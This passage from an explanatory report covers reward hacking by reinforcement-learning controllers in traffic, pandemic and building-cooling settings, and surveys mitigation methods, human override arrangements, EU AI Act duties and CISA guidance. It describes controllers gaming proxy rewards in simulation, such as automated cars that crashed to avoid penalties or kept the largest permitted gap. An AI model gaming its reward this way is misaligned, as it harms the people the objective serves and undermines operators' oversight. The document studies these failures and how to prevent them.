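This definition excludes rewards that were never related to the objective, and it sets a clear threshold, which is the performance of the base policy. A cooling controller that saves less energy than it could is mediocre, but it is not reward hacking if it still outperforms the old rules. Likewise, the tax avoidance in the AI Economist was not reward hacking by the planner, because welfare was still higher than under the other tax systems. The drawback is that when the base policy is poor, a controller can perform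 badly without counting as reward hacking.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If the proxy is reliable only under ordinary behaviour, one remedy is to penalise unusual behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to

maximise expected proxy reward − λ × √χ²

χ² = Σ (new share − old share)² ÷ old share

λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

Each share is the fraction of time a policy spends taking a particular action in a particular situation, with later steps discounted. The old shares come from the base policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under that policy. A proxy with a higher correlation r needs a smaller penalty.

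Dividing by the old share makes rare behaviour expensive. Suppose that the car on the ramp is stationary 0.1% of the time under human driving. A policy that doubles this to 0.2% has a √χ² of about 0.03, while one that stops half the time has a √χ² of 15.8. The theory behind the method guarantees that

gain on intended objective ≥ (1 ÷ r) × (gain on proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. If r is 0.6, the policy that stops half the time would have to raise the proxy by 12.6 standard deviations before this formula guaranteed any improvement. The cautious one would need only 0.025. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the base policy never does.

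A simpler penalty, common in training language models, compares only the probabilities of actions, so it can miss changes that build up slowly. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked much like the base policy, but its patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Comparing the share of time each policy spends in each state detects this difference. Counting those shares directly is impractical in a large simulation, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and use its output to estimate the ratio between the shares.

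These are the median scores on the intended objective over five training runs, where closer to zero is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Proxy with best penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.20 |
| Proxy with best penalty on shares of time | −1.15 | −10.24 |
| Intended objective | −0.93 | −2.65 |

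In both simulations the penalty prevented the collapse in the first row. It achieved 84% of the improvement that training on the intended objective would have brought in traffic, but only 21% in the pandemic. The pandemic base policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and what governments had actually done, and the penalty may have discouraged much better policies because they differed too much from it.

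These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues picked by checking scores on the intended objective. Operators couldn't do that if they had no way to measure the intended objective. The choice of strength matters a great deal, and too strong a penalty is safer than too weak a one. For one version of the penalty in traffic, a quarter of the best strength gave a score of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty, while two and a half times the best strength gave −1.38.

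### Planning for the worst plausible objective

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but take a more pessimistic view. Many different objectives could have a correlation of, say, 0.6 with average speed under human driving. Their method considers all of them and trains the policy to do as well as possible on whichever one is worst for it. This seems to require a search over endless possible rewards, but the worst case has an exact formula:

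worst-case score = r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

G is the gain on the proxy, also in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.6, G is 2 and χ² is 5. The worst-case score is then 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the policy is guaranteed to improve on the trusted one by at least 0.4 standard deviations. The earlier guarantee gives 0.35 for the same policy, so the new one is slightly tighter. If the policy differs more from the trusted one and χ² rises to 20, the worst-case score falls to −2.

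A second version assumes that the intended objective is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, and looks for the weights under which the policy performs worst. This rules out many bizarre objectives. It also shows designers which quantity makes the policy most vulnerable. In the traffic simulation, this was usually the gap between cars.

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with the earlier method, using a different scale for traffic:

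| Method | Traffic, intended objective | Traffic, worst case | Pandemic, intended objective | Pandemic, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −1,004 | 0 | −12.01 | 0 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | −666 | −19,600 | −12.84 | −5,310,000 |
| Worst case, any objective | −750 | −268 | −11.01 | −63 |
| Worst case, weighted sum | −675 | −11,900 | −9.90 | −682,000 |

The worst case improves enormously, but the formula still can't guarantee that any of the learned policies is better than the trusted policy. The trusted policy scores 0 by definition, so a negative score means there is no such guarantee. On the intended objective, the earlier method did slightly better in traffic, and the new ones did better in the pandemic, where the earlier method did worse than the trusted policy.

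The new method is also sensitive to r, which designers have to choose. Of nine values tested from 0.1 to 0.9, the version that allows any objective beat the trusted policy at only two in the traffic simulation and three in the pandemic simulation. Liu and colleagues chose the value with the best worst-case score, which was a successful setting in both simulations. Unlike the earlier selection method, this way of choosing r doesn't require measuring the intended objective.

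They also suggest estimating r from a sample in which someone measures the intended objective. In an office building, occupants could rate their comfort at randomly chosen times. If 100 independent ratings had a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71, and a cautious designer could use the lower figure. But the survey would cover only conditions under the old controller.

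### Repairing the proxy

Another approach changes the reward and leaves the policy free to behave unusually. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction:

new reward = proxy reward + correction

The method trains a policy on the current reward, then shows a person pairs of runs, one from that policy and one from a reference policy, and asks which run is better. If the person prefers a run in which the car merges to one in which it waits, the correction could either raise the reward for merging or lower the reward for waiting. The method favours lowering, on the assumption that most faulty rewards score bad behaviour too highly. It then retrains the policy and repeats the process.

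Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that this worked better than learning a whole reward from preferences and needed far fewer comparisons. But a formula supplied the preferences in their experiments. A person watching a cooling plant's sensor readings might not notice which of two runs left the occupants uncomfortable.

### How much of this applies to real plants?

These experiments show that reward hacking can happen and how it works, but not how often to expect it, because the researchers built the faults on purpose. Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned the training settings to make sure that hacking would occur when training included no penalty.

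The simulated policies also had few constraints. A rule that made the car merge after 30 seconds would have prevented the failure on the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues reasonably object that someone still has to think of the right constraints, and the managers of BCOOLER's plants did struggle to list their limits in advance. But designers can often rule out an extreme outcome without specifying exactly what they want.

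Field controllers usually have a narrow range of actions, as the signs and automated cars on Interstate 24 did. These limits restrict the damage a bad reward can do in one step, but they protect less against a small error that lasts for months, such as water kept too warm because of a miscalibrated thermometer.

Developers have also caught some failures in simulation, such as the crashes that early rewards for the automated cars caused, but a slight loss of comfort is harder to notice than a crash.

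The published accounts of BCOOLER, Meta's airflow controller, the Interstate 24 signs and Lyft's dispatch system contain no confirmed case of reward hacking on live equipment or with real customers. A brief search of research preprints, but not news reports, also found no field case in infrastructure. Pan and colleagues give a deployed example from outside infrastructure, in which YouTube overemphasised watch time at the expense of users' satisfaction.

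The lack of field cases is somewhat reassuring, but detecting one would require measuring the intended objective separately, and few trials did. For example, BCOOLER's tests did not measure occupants' comfort, so a decline in comfort could have gone unnoticed.

Staying close to a trusted policy should suit real plants fairly well, because most already have a conventional controller and years of logs from it. Zhan and colleagues kept their data-centre policy close to earlier controllers' actions, mainly because predictions are unreliable for unfamiliar actions. This probably also gave some protection against a faulty reward.

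That protection weakens as operators give a controller more freedom, as Google planned to do. The sudden shifts in the traffic simulation suggest that good behaviour within narrow limits is weak evidence of good behaviour within wider ones. Each time operators widen the limits, they therefore need to check comfort, journey times or whatever else the reward leaves out.

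## Who can overrule these controllers, and what do law and guidance require?

If a controller pursues the wrong objective, somebody or something has to stop it. Operators of real equipment rely on four arrangements, often in combination:

| Arrangement | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A person carries out the software's advice | Google's cooling recommendations in 2016 | time to judge each recommendation, and the skill to spot a bad one |
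| The software acts, and an operator can switch it off | Google's cooling controller from 2018 | an operator who notices the fault in time and can run the plant without the software |
| An automatic check hands control to a fallback controller | BCOOLER and Trane's rules | sensors that reveal the fault, and a fallback that still works |
| Separate equipment enforces limits that the software can't change | the factory-fitted cruise control in the I-24 cars | the right limits, chosen in advance |

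### Time, a working fallback and the right limits

Operators can supervise advice most easily when decisions are slow. TenneT's operators use GridOptions to plan up to a day ahead, so they have time to compare several switching plans before choosing one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls this "AI-assisted full human control". If a tool produced a recommendation every five minutes, an operator who spent two minutes on each would spend 40% of the working day reviewing them, and might well start approving them unread. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, explain that renewable energy is already causing more frequent congestion and narrower safety margins, which makes it harder for grid operators to make timely decisions.

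An off switch works only if the fault develops slowly enough. Suppose a server room is 3 °C below its limit when a bad setting starts to warm it by half a degree a minute. The room will reach the limit in six minutes. An alarm that sounds 1 °C below the limit leaves two minutes, and if the cooling takes a minute to respond, the operator has one minute to find the cause and act. An earlier alarm would buy time at the price of more false alarms. (RTE's grid competition gave agents a limited alarm budget for this reason.)

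An automatic handover doesn't wait for a person, but it can't respond to faults its sensors miss. The fallback also has to stay in working order. During the BCOOLER tests, Trane's rules ran the plants every other day, so engineers would soon have noticed a problem with the rules. After a permanent rollout, the rules could sit unused for months while engineers replace pumps and recalibrate sensors. Running the plant on its fallback for one day a month would test it and provide a fresh baseline. If the learned controller saves 10%, the extra energy used would be about 0.3% of the plant's total.

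Separate equipment can overrule a controller faster than any operator can. The cruise control in the I-24 cars kept its distance from the vehicle ahead whatever speed the learned controller requested. On the I-24 signs, software guards changed about one in seven eastbound decisions at peak hours. But these limits stop only what their designers foresaw, and a controller can waste energy for months without violating them.

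Outsiders can't easily tell how often people use these powers, and Luo and colleagues give no figures for BCOOLER. One of their tests paused in August 2021, but that alone doesn't show that the controller misbehaved, since engineers also stop tests for maintenance or software changes. Confirming that a controller was suspended for bad control would require a statement from the operator, the developer or a regulator about what went wrong.

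### How well do people supervise automation?

Someone who supervises a reliable controller has little to do until it fails. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which operators who have become passive supervisors struggle to find the cause of a failure and choose the right response. According to *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, power and traffic operators work in enclosed rooms and get most of their information through machines, so one faulty sensor can mislead both the operator and the software.

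Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured how people cope with such failures in simulated air traffic control (*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*). They asked 204 students to keep aircraft from passing too close to one another. For half of them, the automation changed an aircraft's altitude by itself, while for the others it only highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths and left them to decide whether to act. Both versions dealt with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

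Students whose automation acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, although they resolved about as many. That delay could be serious for aircraft or cars, but it matters much less in a cooling plant that changes its settings every five minutes. The experiment may also understate the problem, because its automation failed one time in five, which keeps people alert. An operator whose controller fails once a year gets far less practice. But professionals might do better than these students, who had about two hours' preparation.

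Students were also less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they rated their workload higher. For each point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving one fell by a factor of 1.75, which would take someone who usually resolves 80% of them down to about 70%. The evidence on trust is less consistent. In an earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, people responded more slowly as their trust in the automation rose, but in this one they resolved more of the missed conflicts as their trust rose.

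Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested advice from an RL agent in a simulated chemical plant. Its reward was

r = −Σ |measurement − setpoint|

The 47 participants dealt with faults such as a failed pressure controller, some with the agent's advice and some without. Those with advice reacted sooner and reported a lower task load, but they recovered the plant about as often as the others and performed worse overall. When many alarms sounded at once, they found it hard to follow the recommendations precisely.

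These results are weak evidence either way. The abstract reports that advice improved situational awareness (people's grasp of what is happening in the plant), but the results section reports that it was lower. The stated group sizes, 23 and 25, also add up to 48. Because Abbas and colleagues treated the agent's advice as optimal throughout, the experiment couldn't show whether people would catch bad advice. TenneT's test of GridOptions with its own operators couldn't show this either.

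People do leave AI mistakes uncorrected in other settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Annotating data is very different from running a grid, but the result suggests a simple precaution for control rooms, which is to make recommendations as easy to reject as to accept.

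### What counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extensive requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this category narrowly. A system belongs to it only if it directly protects the infrastructure from risks of physical harm or damage, and only if its user is an organisation that a member state has designated as critical. The Commission excludes systems that merely improve efficiency or cut costs. Its examples include:

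| Use of AI | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting traffic lights | Yes |
| Analysing traffic flow without directly changing anything | No |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability | Yes |
| Warning grid operators of a likely outage, as one precaution among several | No |

The examples don't include cooling controllers. A cooling controller that only saves energy would probably fall outside the category, even if its mistakes could overheat the servers, because the test depends on what a system protects rather than what it could damage. Traffic lights don't fit this test neatly, since designers usually reward signal controllers for reducing delay, but the Commission includes them because they directly affect road safety. Learned speed limits like Tennessee's would probably qualify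 too, if a designated European road authority used them.

Grid tools are harder to classify because the last two examples in the table are so similar. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that, in the Commission's view, human involvement does not prevent a high-risk classification. The draft guidelines aren't binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), a newsletter article, gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

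### Human oversight, but not yet

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it safely, with a button or a similar procedure. The article covers stopping the system well, but it sets no minimum time for an operator to react and doesn't require anyone to practise running the plant by hand.

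These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for high-risk systems in infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. The duties stay the same in substance, and organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to meet staff competence and training requirements.

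McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that infrastructure systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A city that introduces traffic lights with a learned controller in mid-2027 could therefore run them for about three years before the duties apply.

The exemption is hard to apply to controllers that keep learning. Engineers retrained BCOOLER's networks every day, and the I-24 system had gone through 16 software releases by the end of its first year. New network weights may not count as a design change, but a new reward or a wider range of permitted actions arguably does.

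### Guidance from cyber agencies

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems, so the guidance covers cooling controllers that the AI Act would probably leave out. Following the guidance is voluntary.

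CISA and its partners recommend a failsafe that returns any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to switch. They want operators, rather than vendors, to control whether AI features are on. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

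The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. The guidance allows for thresholds or readings from other sensors that bring a person in only when something looks wrong, which is closer to what Trane and Google did than human approval of every action. Requiring that approval would rule out the way most of the field-tested controllers work. The I-24 signs, for example, update every 30 seconds.

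Its network advice is harder to reconcile with automatic control. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant to the AI without a permanent route back in that an attacker could use. This suits an advisory tool, but Google's cloud-based controller needs a route back in to deliver new settings every five minutes.

### A dated record of the objective

To tell whether a controller has gone wrong, operators need to know what its designers wanted and assumed. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document that records what a learning system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, and what evidence would challenge their assumptions. The designers update it as the system changes. Existing formats such as model cards describe a model at one moment, so they don't cover what happens after retraining or when people respond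 to the system.

Gilbert and colleagues cite Los Gatos, California, where routing algorithms helped congest suburban roads by recommending a shortcut. A shortcut may save time for the first few drivers, but it stops doing so when everyone follows the recommendation.

The paper's appendix applies the format to Project Flow, a traffic-control project. The early rewards for the I-24 cars illustrate what a record of this kind could contain:

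| Objective | Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the car's own fuel use | a car can't gain by ending a run early | cars crashed to avoid further penalties |
| Add a point per step and a penalty for bad gaps | saving one car's fuel also saves fuel in the traffic around it | the traffic as a whole saved nothing |
| Reduce fuel use by the car and the 24 behind it | any gap within the limits is acceptable | the car kept the largest gap allowed |

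Those problems appeared in simulation, but a record may be even more useful once a controller is running. For example, if Luo and colleagues had published a dated entry for each limit they relaxed during BCOOLER's tests, readers could have compared violations before and after each change.

Gilbert and colleagues maintain a public collection of Reward Reports and invite contributions, but this doesn't show that operators have adopted the practice. In the paper's main example, researchers from universities and the AI company Hugging Face describe BlenderBot 3, a chatbot made by Meta. Outsiders can document the design choices a company publishes, but they usually can't know that an engineer relaxed a temperature limit last week, or why.
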